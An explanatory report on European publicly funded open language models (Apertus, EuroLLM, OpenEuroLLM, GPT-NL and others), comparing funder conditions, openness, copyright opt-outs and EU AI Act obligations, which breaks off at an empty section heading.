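# Safety, data and legal conditions on publicly funded open AI models

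## What are publicly funded open models, and what is attached to their release?

A publicly funded open model is a language model that a government, an international body or a public research institution has mostly funded, with money or supercomputer time, and that anyone may download and run. Switzerland, Germany, Poland, Slovenia and the Netherlands each have a national project of this kind, though the Dutch one has moved away from open release, and the European Union funds others. Developers tend to give two reasons for the expense, language coverage and independence. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), which describes an EU-funded model, argues that existing open models serve many European languages poorly. The German consortium Soofi wants industry to have a European alternative to American and Chinese systems.

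Each release carries conditions. The developers may have left text out of the training data because its owners objected, published a description of that data, tested the model for harmful answers, or forbidden certain uses. A funder may have required such a measure, a law may require it of everyone, or the developers may have thought it right. Outsiders often find it hard to tell which reason applies.

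### How developers train a model

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. The Swiss model Apertus comes in two versions, one with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion. Developers start from random values and adjust them in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a short word or a fragment of a longer one) in an enormous body of text, and a training program adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. *Apertus*, the technical report on the first Swiss release (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), puts the pretraining text at 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages.

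Pretraining produces a base model, which mainly continues whatever text a user gives it. It may well respond to a question with more questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on sample instructions with good answers, and often on judgements about which of two answers is better. Refusals of dangerous requests mostly come from this stage. Post-training is small compared with pretraining. The EuroLLM team used about 10.6 million examples for it, after pretraining on some 4 trillion tokens. Disputes over copyright and personal data therefore mainly concern the pretraining text, while those over behaviour arise mainly from post-training.

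Text in such quantities comes from the web, and few public projects collect it themselves. Most start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, or more often from a filtered version built by others, such as FineWeb, HPLT or Nemotron-CC. The filtering can be crude. For most of its non-English text, the EuroLLM team removed documents shorter than 200 characters and any page containing "lorem ipsum", the word "javascript" or a curly bracket. A second program then scored each page from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the team kept the highest-scoring pages for the last phases of training.

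Much of this reliance on other people's crawls is due to a lack of money. *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026) draws on eight interviews with people from seven initiatives, most of which build models. OpenEuroLLM, a large EU-funded consortium, told the interviewers that its budget covered neither its own crawling nor licences for text. A project that uses an existing crawl is limited to the sites the crawl's operator chose to visit, and can only remove material afterwards.

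Website owners can use robots.txt, a text file on their site, to tell crawlers which pages they may fetch. The file doesn't block access, so it works only if the crawler's operator chooses to obey it, as Common Crawl does. It also affects only visits made while it is in place. A newspaper that shut out AI crawlers in 2024 may still have its pages from 2019 in older archives, and whoever trains on those archives has to decide whether to remove them.

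### Open weights and full openness

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, regardless of how much is known about its training data. Users can run Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, for example, on private machines and adapt it, but they cannot find out in detail what text it was trained on. Hernández-Cano and colleagues complain that developers of such models often disclose little about the data beyond the number of tokens.

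A fully open model also comes with its training code, and with its training data or the means to rebuild most of that data. Apertus 70B, the same size as the Llama model, is fully open. Its developers published the data preparation scripts, the training code, the evaluation code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. This access matters for any promise about data, because outsiders need the remaining data to test a claim that the developers removed certain pages.

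Some projects fall slightly short of the full definition, and not always for bad reasons. Soofi reports that about 99% of its training mixture is publicly obtainable. Most of the rest is a commercially licensed archive of 916 German newspaper and trade-press sources. The consortium provides statistics about the archive but does not share it. Paying publishers for text, which many of them presumably prefer to having it scraped, therefore makes the model somewhat less open.

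### The main projects

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, using the centre's Alps supercomputer in Lugano. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) announced the current version, which adds support for images and audio, as well as an optional mode for reasoning before answering.

EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM are both EU-funded and easy to confuse. EuroLLM is a group made up mainly of universities, and it acknowledges support from Horizon Europe (the EU's research programme), the European Research Council and EuroHPC (the EU's supercomputing body). OpenEuroLLM is a separate consortium with a grant from the Digital Europe Programme, and it released its first model only this month. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) dates the announcement to 2 December.

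| Project | Public funder or backer | Latest model (parameters) | Release | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland) | ETH Zurich, EPFL, Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Apertus 1.5 (8 and 70 billion) | 24 July 2026; first version September 2025 | Apache 2.0, plus an acceptable use policy |
| OpenEuroLLM (EU) | Digital Europe Programme | Prelude 9B (9.1 billion) | 2 December 2026, base model only | Apache 2.0 |
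| EuroLLM (EU) | Horizon Europe, European Research Council, EuroHPC | EuroLLM-22B (22.6 billion) | December 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Soofi (Germany) | Federal economics ministry | Soofi S (31.6 billion, about 3.2 billion active per token) | Closed beta as of August 2026 | Permissive licence promised |
| GPT-NL (Netherlands) | Economic affairs ministry | GPT-NL (26 billion) | Pilots of a beta since February 2026 | Free for research, paid for commercial use |
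| PLLuM (Poland) | Ministry of Digital Affairs | A family of models | Openly released | Open source; the ministry owns the rights |
| GaMS (Slovenia) | Public research funds | A family of small models | Work continuing in June 2026 | Open source |

Apache 2.0, the most common entry in the last column, is a permissive licence that allows any use, including commercial use, and requires little more than attribution. Some models released under it have further conditions. To download the weights of Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* from the main download site, users must log in, share an email address and accept an acceptable use policy as well as the licence. The European Commission's translation department has released a model adapted from Mixtral 8x7B, which was made by the French company Mistral. According to the trade publication Slator, the department's model also has the Apache licence, but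 only legal entities based in the EU can access it.

The label "fully open" also needs qualifying for OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*. The consortium had published the data for the main phase of training but was still preparing the data for the last phase, when developers usually switch to their best text.

GPT-NL has changed its release plans the most. TNO, the Dutch research organisation, promised an open model when it announced the project in *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023). Drabczyk and Tarkowski found that the team still plans to release code and data, but that the model itself now has two licences, one free for researchers and one that businesses pay for. The team wants the fees to cover further development, and it assumes that Dutch competition law would forbid putting a publicly funded model on the market for free. According to GPT-NL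 (2026), a share of the income also goes to the organisations that supplied training data.

### Who imposed the condition?

Conditions on a release can come from the funder, general law or the developers. A funder condition is a requirement written into a call for proposals, a grant agreement, a contract or an award of computing time. For example, Drabczyk and Tarkowski report that OpenEuroLLM's models must be available for commercial use because Digital Europe funding depends on it. General laws apply to developers regardless of who funds them, and the most relevant here are the EU's AI Act and copyright rules. The developers choose any other conditions themselves.

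The line between laws and funder conditions is not always clear. A Slovenian statute on research and innovation requires openness for technology built with public money, and the GaMS team cites it as a reason for publishing its models. Although it is a law, it works like a funder condition because it doesn't bind a company spending its own money.

Apertus shows how the sorting goes in practice.

The open licence seems to have been the developers' choice. EPFL presents openness as an aim of the Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind the model, and mentions no outside body that required it. But the developers are public institutions working on a public machine. Funder and developer are nearly the same people, so a written demand from the funder might have changed very little.

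**The opt-out filtering** is partly a legal matter and partly a choice. EU copyright law lets rights holders reserve their work against general text and data mining, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they designed their filters to meet the data provisions of the AI Act. They also applied robots.txt files from January 2025 to crawls from earlier years, removing pages that nobody had objected to when they were first crawled. This retroactive filtering appears to reflect their own view of good conduct.

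Projects can apply the same filter for different reasons. PLLuM relies on the copyright exception open to everyone, so it must respect opt-outs to use the text legally. OpenEuroLLM believes it can rely on the exception for scientific research, which has no opt-out, but it tries to respect opt-outs anyway.

**The training summary** is an account of a model's training content, which the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models (those that can do a wide range of tasks) to publish on an official template. The requirement applies even if the model has a free licence or the provider is Swiss, as long as the model is offered in the EU. The Apertus team has at least published a summary. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an evaluation by a research group in Dublin, records that it was last updated on 17 July 2026, a week before the launch.

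**The safety tests** are mostly a choice, and the reason is a matter of arithmetic. The Act presumes that a model needs safety duties once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary sums a computer performs. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token. Swiss AI gives 17 trillion tokens for the larger Apertus 1.5 model, so the estimate is

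6 × (70 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^24,

which is about 30% below the line. The team tested anyway. Its list for version 1.5 includes WMDP, which measures knowledge useful for making weapons, and MultiJail, which tries to talk a model out of its refusals in several languages. OpenEuroLLM, by contrast, put out Prelude with no safety tuning and no refusal behaviour at all, with a warning not to use it as a chatbot. Neither its grant nor the AI Act stood in the way. A base model is admittedly a tool for researchers more than for the public, and the consortium expects to release a post-trained version within weeks.

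The sorting matters first because developers can drop a voluntary measure with any new release. Swiss AI intends to issue new weights at least twice a year, partly to act on requests to delete personal data, and Public AI expects Apertus 2 in "months, not years" (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). The commitment to opt-outs may already have weakened slightly. In 2025 Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote that they excluded documents whenever the owners had opted out through robots.txt, while the description of Apertus 1.5 promises respect for opt-outs "where possible". The new wording may only reflect legal caution or the addition of images and audio, but no funder or statute obviously prevents Swiss AI from ceasing to apply opt-outs retroactively.

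Meta and Mistral must publish the same kind of training summary as the Swiss universities when they offer a new general-purpose model in the EU, so a summary is not evidence that public funding leads to better conduct. The retroactive filtering and a funder's insistence on open release might be such evidence. A ministry can write conditions into its next call for proposals without waiting for a parliament to act. Unlike voluntary measures, these conditions bind every team that takes the money.

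## What do public funders require in writing?

Public funders normally publish their calls for proposals, but signed agreements are much harder to find. Outsiders therefore learn about funders' conditions mostly from the calls and from what developers say they agreed to.

### The call behind OpenEuroLLM

In February 2024 the European Commission offered up to €25 million for an open-source European foundation model, a large general model that others can adapt to their own purposes. OpenEuroLLM won the grant, which was to cover half of each participant's costs, or three-quarters for small and medium-sized companies.

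EU Grants' call *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024) required the winner to release the model under an open licence, along with its training data, algorithms and weights. The Commission presented the release of all these parts as a departure from existing open-source models. The call suggests that the funder had asked for most of this before OpenEuroLLM committed to publishing everything, although Drabczyk and Tarkowski describe that commitment as one of the consortium's own choices.

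It is less clear whether funders require commercial use to be allowed. One participant in a Digital Europe project told Drabczyk and Tarkowski that the programme requires commercially usable outputs, and this belief affects which copyright exception projects think they can use. The part of the call on foundation models does not state this requirement, but it describes a model for "industrial and public services exploitation" that smaller European companies in particular should be able to adapt. A licence that barred commercial use would defeat that purpose, so the participant's reading is reasonable. The grant agreement may be more explicit.

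One passage in the call appears to conflict with the promise of an open licence. Citing security concerns, the Commission wrote that a body established in the EU, and free of control by a non-EU country, would license the model to "European actors meeting the necessary conditions". The call also limits transfers and licensing, with details in the Commission's model grant agreement. Read strictly, these terms resemble those for the Commission translation department's adapted Mixtral model, which is available only to legal entities based in the EU. Yet OpenEuroLLM released Prelude 9B under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone in the world use it. The reason is unclear from the call. The Commission may have meant only to say who should issue the licence, or it may have dropped the restriction when it negotiated the grant.

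The Commission set few conditions on the content of the training data. The published datasets must be "properly anonymized", which is a condition about personal data. This part of the call does not mention copyright or opt-outs, although another part of the same document, worth €20 million and meant for collecting language data, names both the 2019 copyright directive and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

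The duty to publish training data may also be hard to carry out legally, because a funder's contract can't remove the rights of the people who wrote the text. An interviewee told Drabczyk and Tarkowski that sharing copyrighted training text is a problem under most countries' versions of the text and data mining exceptions. The interviewee had hoped that the research exception's clause on verifying results would justify sharing, but lawyers thought the clause too weak. HPLT, one of the projects that the Commission told applicants to build on, spent €6 million cleaning web text in 200 languages, and it is legally uncertain whether anyone may share the result.

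Safety testing appears in two places. Applicants should pay attention to the model's performance, transparency and security, using suitable tests that comply with the AI Act, which was not yet in force. The performance indicators also include validating the safety of the "deployable model". Neither passage specifies a harm to test for, a benchmark, a passing score or a person to decide whether the model has passed. The indicators for language quality are more definite, since the Commission counts the official EU languages in which the model gets a state-of-the-art score on a standard benchmark.

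Prelude 9B has no safety tuning, but it would be hard to argue that its release broke the funder's terms, because it is a base model meant for researchers and the indicator applies to a model ready for deployment. Whether the consortium meets the condition depends on the post-trained version and on what the Commission accepts as validation.

Outside experts scored proposals out of five for relevance, implementation and impact, and a proposal needed at least three points on each and ten overall. Openness and safety counted as part of a proposal's fit with the aims of the call and its likely results, without separate scores. After signature, the Commission can reduce the final payment if a project breaches its agreement. The agreement's first annex lists what each project must deliver, but no public copy of OpenEuroLLM's annex has been found. The Commission amended the call in May 2024, but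 according to the European Commission's *Making available a high performing open-source European foundation model for fine-tuning* (2024), the update did not change the topic conditions, eligibility rules or evaluation criteria.

A written duty to share does not always lead to sharing. The study by Drabczyk and Tarkowski covers seven initiatives, including a repository of publications on climate change. The repository's staff asked for data from an institution running an EU-funded project that was obliged to share its research outcomes. The project refused to release the data for model training.

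### Rules for computing time

The Digital Europe grant was not meant to cover the main training run. The Commission told applicants to get their computing from public facilities such as EuroHPC's. A 2024 Horizon Europe call for models that handle several kinds of data took the same approach. According to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, applicants could spend up to 10% of the budget on computing to develop code and run small experiments. They had to look elsewhere for most of the remaining computing.

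EuroHPC therefore acts as a second funder, with a chance to add conditions of its own. It has added few. The 2024 rules for its AI and data-intensive access mode, published by EuroHPC JU (2024), offered allocations such as 50,000 node hours on the Italian supercomputer Leonardo, where a node is one of the many linked computers that make up the machine. In return, a team had to:

- submit a final report within three months of finishing;
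- credit EuroHPC in its publications, using a set form of words;
- help with publicity material if asked;
- refrain from using the results for military purposes.

A missing report could disqualify every member of the research group from future awards. The document contains nothing on releasing a model, testing it or where its training data may come from. It refers applicants to a separate access policy and terms of reference, which may add requirements.

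The ban on military use is the only restriction of its kind in these European documents, and it looks weak for an open model. It binds the team that received the computing time, but not people who later download the weights under Apache 2.0, since they have made no such promise to EuroHPC and the licence doesn't prohibit military use.

Under EuroHPC's general rules, any European organisation can apply to do open-science research, which EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* describes as work whose results are available for open access. But "results" may only mean a paper. According to the University of Stuttgart's guidance on EuroHPC access, teams with regular or extreme-scale allocations must publish in the scientific literature and present at conferences. A team could apparently do both and still keep its model weights private.

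The newer AI schemes have not changed much. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) has a stated focus on "ethical" AI, but reviewers judge applications on excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. For users of its AI Factories, which are supercomputing centres with support services for AI developers, EuroHPC JU lists three general commitments: acknowledgement, dissemination events and a final report. Individual calls can add others.

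The standard duties may be so light because EuroHPC took over its review process at the end of 2022 from PRACE, a partnership that had given European researchers access to supercomputers since 2010. Duties to publish and to file a report suit a physics simulation well enough, but a language model is itself a product that millions of people could use.

OpenEuroLLM's own allocation of computing time may have stricter terms. Its *First year progress and next steps* (2026) describes the allocation as "strategic" computing time on four major EuroHPC machines. The rules for that award could not be found either.

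### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

In February 2026 the Commission and EuroHPC launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition that required a model with at least 400 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the larger Apertus model. The main prize, for a single winner, was up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year.

The fullest public statement of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge's conditions comes from CINECA, a supercomputing centre in Italy. Its *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) lists full alignment with the AI Act and with open-science principles, "including open weights and architecture". A private company established and controlled in the EU had to lead the project. In *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the European Commission expected open models that public authorities, scientists and businesses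 across Europe could use. DIGITAL SME's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, a notice from a trade association for smaller technology companies, likewise lists commitments to open science, AI Act compliance and broad access.

None of these announcements mentions publishing the training data. The open-science principles might cover it, and the guide for applicants may say more, but the Commission appears to have asked for less openness in 2026 than in 2024. The change in who leads the work may explain this, since a company that expects to earn money from a model has more reason than a university to keep the details of its training data private.

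Nor do the announcements mention safety tests, though the reference to the AI Act could bring them in indirectly. The competition favours mixture-of-experts designs, in which only some of the parameters process each token, and only those count in the rule of thumb for training compute. Suppose the winner trains on 15 trillion tokens, as the first Apertus team did. The number of active parameters at which the model reaches the Act's threshold is then

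10^25 ÷ (6 × 15 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^11,

or about 110 billion. A 400-billion-parameter model that used more than this for each token would be presumed to need safety duties, while one that used 40 billion would fall well short. The same sentence in the competition rules could thus require a serious safety programme or almost none, depending on an engineering decision.

In June 2026, the European Commission announced that it had selected EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build a model for all 24 official EU languages. *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) promises that the model will be open-source and openly available, but names no licence or safety test.

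Even so, the terms are firmer than those of the Large AI Grand Challenge, an earlier competition under the same EU project, AI-BOOST. Winners had to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters. They could then release it under a non-commercial licence or, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, just publish their research findings. A winner could therefore receive public computing time without letting anyone download the model.

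Some EU funding falls between these positions. A 2025 Horizon Europe call for models to assist scientific research, as reproduced on CORDIS, expects teams to release them as open models with their source code and, where possible, their training data, "unless justified otherwise". Openness is therefore the default, and a team that wants an exception has to explain why. The official who reads the explanation has a good deal of discretion over whether to accept it.

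### National funders

Drabczyk and Tarkowski write that publicly funded projects have a mandate to publish open-source models. They add that there is agreement that the weights must be open, but much uncertainty about what else the mandate involves. The contracts are not easy to find, so Drabczyk and Tarkowski's interviews are also the main evidence for the national cases, which differ a lot.

Slovenia has the clearest rule. According to the GaMS team, the Scientific Research and Innovation Activities Act requires openness, which the team also regards as a moral obligation. In June 2026, after two years of talks, the Slovenian National Library agreed to let the team use its digitised collection, including works still in copyright, on the condition that the team gives the library the datasets it builds from the collection. The library can then offer those datasets to later research projects.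 This resembles a funder's condition, except that the library provides text instead of money.

In Poland, the Ministry of Digital Affairs commissioned PLLuM and owns the intellectual property rights. Ownership gives a ministry more control than a grant condition does, because an owner can decide on the release and licence itself, while a grant-giver has to persuade or penalise a developer who would rather not release a model. A later minister could also use that control to keep the next version closed. PLLuM was commissioned for use by civil servants, businesses of all sizes and researchers, but the contract's wording on licences, data and testing is not publicly known.

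Germany's economics ministry funds Soofi, and there is even less evidence of what it requires in writing. The consortium told Drabczyk and Tarkowski that it would "most probably" choose Apache 2.0 or MIT, so the ministry had presumably not specified a licence. The ministry may have required open release in general terms and left the choice of licence to the developers, or the developers may have chosen openness themselves.

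### GPT-NL and Dutch competition law

The Dutch case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that public money should lead to open models. Drabczyk and Tarkowski report that the GPT-NL team charges businesses partly because it believes a free model built with public money would hinder competition and so break Dutch law.

Requiring commercial users to buy a licence reduces the advantage that a publicly funded model has over its competitors. A company that trains a model with its own money has to recover the cost from its customers. If the state has already paid a rival's costs, the rival can charge nothing, and the company may lose business even if its model is better. Researchers can still use the publicly funded model for free, since few of them would otherwise pay for a competing model.

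The GPT-NL team's argument may be weaker than the team assumes. Businesses can already download capable models from Meta and others for free, so it is unclear how much extra harm a free Dutch model would do. Companies that build products on language models, some of them Dutch, would benefit from it. EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM have released models under Apache 2.0 with EU money, and the Commission asked OpenEuroLLM for an open licence. The GaMS team thinks Slovenian law requires roughly what the GPT-NL team thinks Dutch law forbids.

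None of this refutes the team's legal view, because two countries can have opposite rules, and Dutch law on what public bodies may sell does not bind a commission in Brussels. But Drabczyk and Tarkowski describe that view as an assumption and cite no statute or ruling for it. TNO was also promising an open model in 2023, which suggests that not everyone saw the legal obstacle at the start.

The team's second reason for charging is that it shares revenue with its data providers, and this reason would remain even if a court rejected the first. GPT-NL negotiated collectively with a group of Dutch data providers called the Content Board. Each provider's share depends on how much text it contributed and how much of that text the developers used. If the commercial licence had been free, there would have been no licence fees to share, and some providers might not have joined. A project that wants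 to pay for clean data and release its model for free needs another source of money.

If the team is right about the law, a Dutch ministry could not simply write free commercial release into its next funding call. It would be worth asking the competition authority before another project plans around the same assumption.

### Which conditions do funders write down most often?

Openness is the most common condition about the model itself. It appears in the Digital Europe call, the Frontier challenge, the Horizon Europe call for scientific models and, according to the GaMS team, Slovenian law. What must be open varies, from the weights and architecture to the whole training set. European control is also a frequent concern, at least in EU programmes. The Commission restricted the Digital Europe grant on security grounds and required applicants to declare who owns and controls them. Only EU-controlled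 companies could lead a bid for the Frontier challenge.

Safety testing is rarely a condition of funding, but respect for copyright opt-outs is even less common. The Digital Europe call includes safety testing as an indicator. Respect for opt-outs is missing from the foundation-model part of that call, from EuroHPC's 2024 access rules and from the announcements of the Frontier challenge. Funders seem to have relied on general law for this. Citing the law in a call can still be useful, because it can give the funder its own remedy. For example, the Commission could reduce a grant without waiting for a regulator or a court to act.

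The comparison covers only Europe. We found no call, contract or award terms for the US National Science Foundation's support of Ai2, a non-profit institute that publishes fully open models, or for the state-backed programmes in South Korea, Japan, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

In the table, "required" means the funder or a statute imposes the condition. "Encouraged" covers aims, indicators and softer wording such as "should". "Absent" means the main published rules do not contain the condition, and "not found" means no published wording turned up, although some may exist.

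| Funder or programme | Open release | Open licence | Commercial use allowed | Training data published | Compliance with named laws | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Europe, 2024 (OpenEuroLLM) | Required | Required | Required, according to a participant | Required, after anonymisation | Encouraged (AI Act) | Encouraged |
| EuroHPC AI access mode, 2024 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
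| Frontier AI Grand Challenge, 2026 (EUROPA) | Required | Not found | Encouraged | Not found | Required (AI Act) | Not found |
| Horizon Europe, 2025 (scientific models) | Encouraged | Not found | Not found | Encouraged | Not found | Not found |
| Slovenian public research funds (GaMS) | Required by statute, according to the team | Required by statute, according to the team | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
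| Polish digital affairs ministry (PLLuM) | Not found | Not found; ministry owns the rights | Encouraged | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| German economics ministry (Soofi) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Dutch economic affairs ministry (GPT-NL) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

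## What does the EU AI Act require of these models, and have they complied?

The AI Act's main rules for publicly funded models are in Article 53, which applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. A provider can be a company, a public authority or any other body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name. Public funding does not exempt a provider from these rules, though releasing the model under an open licence exempts it from some of them.

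### The four duties

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an annotated online copy of the current law, lists four duties: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

Technical documentation covers how the provider trained and tested the model and how well it performed. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it also covers the architecture, the data, the computing resources and the energy consumption. Providers don't have to publish any of it, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask to see it. National authorities can request it through the Office.

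Providers must give a different set of documents to companies that build products on their models, without waiting for a request. These must explain what the model can and cannot do, how to integrate it and where its training data came from, in enough detail for the companies to meet their own legal duties. Providers can still protect trade secrets.

The copyright policy must show how the provider will comply with EU copyright law, and in particular how it will use "state-of-the-art technologies" to find and respect opt-outs. A university relying on the research exception, which does not let rightsholders opt out, may argue that it has no opt-outs to respect.

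The public training summary is the only one of the four that providers must publish. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the official template as a six-page form in three parts. In the first part, providers identify themselves and the model and give the rough size of the training data. In the second, they list their sources, such as public datasets, licensed archives, their own crawling, user data and synthetic text. The third covers opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. The form is meant to help people such as authors and publishers enforce their rights.

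Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use, are exempt from both documentation duties but still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but will guide its enforcement, give the reason that an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data used for training". This is true of a model released with little more than its weights, but less true of Apertus, since anyone can download most of its training text. Swiss AI still has to fill in the same summary form.

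The open-source exemption also spares providers outside the EU from appointing a representative inside it, which matters to Swiss providers. A provider that charges for commercial use, as GPT-NL's does, loses the exemption and must meet all the duties.

It is less clear whether Apertus 1.5 qualifies for the open-source exemption. Its users have to share an email address, and the Commission treats the collection of personal data as a kind of payment unless the data are used only to keep the model secure. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) leaves the field for an EU representative unfilled, which would be consistent with the team relying on the exemption. If the email requirement disqualified Apertus, the team would need a representative and both sets of documents.

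### Who is the provider?

When a consortium develops a model, it can be unclear who must meet these obligations. The European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but in a particular case it may decide that the consortium itself is the provider. Apertus's training summary lists the Swiss National AI Institute as the provider.

A government department can also be a provider. Under the guidelines, anyone who has a model developed and then places it on the market is its provider, so Poland's digital affairs ministry would have a provider's duties if it released PLLuM in its own name.

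Uploading a model to a public repository for download counts as placing it on the market, according to the Commission's examples, so universities have little room to argue that they are not on a market. The Act refers to supply "in the course of a commercial activity", but that supply can be free of charge. The Act also excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release. Prelude 9B is mainly a research tool, but its Apache 2.0 licence lets any company build a product on it.

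Very small models may fall outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models. As a rough guide, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. EuroLLM-22B is well above this threshold, at roughly 5.4 × 10^23 operations, based on its 22.6 billion parameters and about 4 trillion tokens of pretraining text. The Commission raised the threshold after a public consultation because its earlier examples included models that universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, which it thought did not represent what the Act should cover. Because the threshold is only a guide, the Act can still exclude a narrow model above it or cover a versatile one below it.

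A team that adapts someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing used for the original. Even then, its duties cover only its changes and the data it added. Few adaptations are currently that large. The Commission's own translation department, which adapted Mixtral 8x7B, is therefore probably not a provider.

### Dates, amendments and fines

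Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date, including both versions of Apertus, EuroLLM-22B and Prelude 9B. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They don't have to retrain a model or remove learned information from it where this is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify any such case in both the copyright policy and the training summary.

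The EU has since amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Lawmakers postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2027 and 2028 (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, *Studying AI Act Mentions*, 2026). The European Commission's *AI Act* lists a new ban, effective this month, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Article 53 seems unchanged. The Commission marks amended passages in its copy, which follows the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, and that article has no such marks.

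For the first year the Commission could not enforce any of these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, ask a provider to reduce risks or recall the model, and impose fines. Refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A recall would be less effective for an open model than for a commercial chatbot, because people who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.

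The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google, the percentage determines the maximum. A university consortium has little turnover from its model, so its maximum would probably be €15 million, three-fifths of the maximum funding the Commission offered in the call that OpenEuroLLM won. The Commission would presumably fine a public project far less, but the law sets no lower maximum for such projects.

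The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Since then, large companies have had most of the visible attention. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission has also faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). A university with an incomplete form is therefore unlikely to be an early enforcement target.

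It could still become one later. Under draft Commission rules, the five-year time limit for imposing fines would restart with each of six investigative steps, up to a total of ten years, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. Companies that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office about its provider.

### Do the safety duties apply?

The Act's safety duties are for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes above 10^25 floating-point operations. In its guidelines the European Commission accepts the six-operations rule of thumb for large dense models, meaning those that use all their parameters on every token. For the first Apertus 70B, which its developers trained on 15 trillion tokens, the calculation is

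6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues give 6.74 × 10^24, about 7% more. The Commission allows providers' estimates to be off by up to 30%. Even if the true figure were 30% above their estimate, it would be about 8.8 × 10^24, still under the threshold.

Soofi S uses only about 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion parameters on each token. With about 27 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

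6 × (3.2 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 5.2 × 10^23,

or about a twentieth of the threshold. The Commission's formula is for dense models, so one could argue about which parameters to count. It makes no difference here, because counting all 31.6 billion gives about 5.1 × 10^24.

Apertus 1.5 comes closest to the threshold, at about 7 × 10^24 operations for its 17 trillion text tokens. That figure leaves out the images and audio it was also trained on. A 70-billion-parameter model reaches the threshold at about 23.8 trillion tokens, so the images and audio would have to add almost 7 trillion. The Swiss National AI Institute reports using at most a billion images. If the model saw each image once, the images would have to average nearly 7,000 tokens each, which is implausible. The next version might have less room, because a 100-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text would just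 cross the threshold.

A small model can benefit from a great deal of computing that its provider doesn't have to count. The provider can leave out the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs it used to teach the smaller one. It can also leave out the generation of publicly available synthetic text, and public projects rely heavily on public datasets.

Below the threshold, public projects have no automatic duty under the Act to:

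- evaluate the model, including through attempts to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the machines it runs on from cyberattacks.

The European Commission can still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It would first have to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission expects that standard to rise as the leading models improve. No model in this group is near the frontier, so designation looks very unlikely.

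The computing threshold doesn't rise automatically, although the Commission can change it. A public model could therefore cross it while remaining well behind the best commercial ones. EUROPA, the consortium building a model of at least 400 billion parameters, is the most likely to face this problem. The Commission expects providers to estimate how much computing they will use before the main training run starts, and to notify it within two weeks if they expect to cross the threshold. A provider can argue in its notification that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, but it has to prove this, and the duties apply in the meantime. Safety measures are not enough to prove it, because the Commission regards them as ways to manage the risk and not as evidence that there is none.

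Crossing the threshold would also end the open-source exemption. EUROPA would then have to meet the safety duties and provide both sets of documents, however permissive its licence. Some of the safety duties are poorly suited to an open model. For example, protecting weights against theft achieves little once anyone can download them.

### How good are the training summaries?

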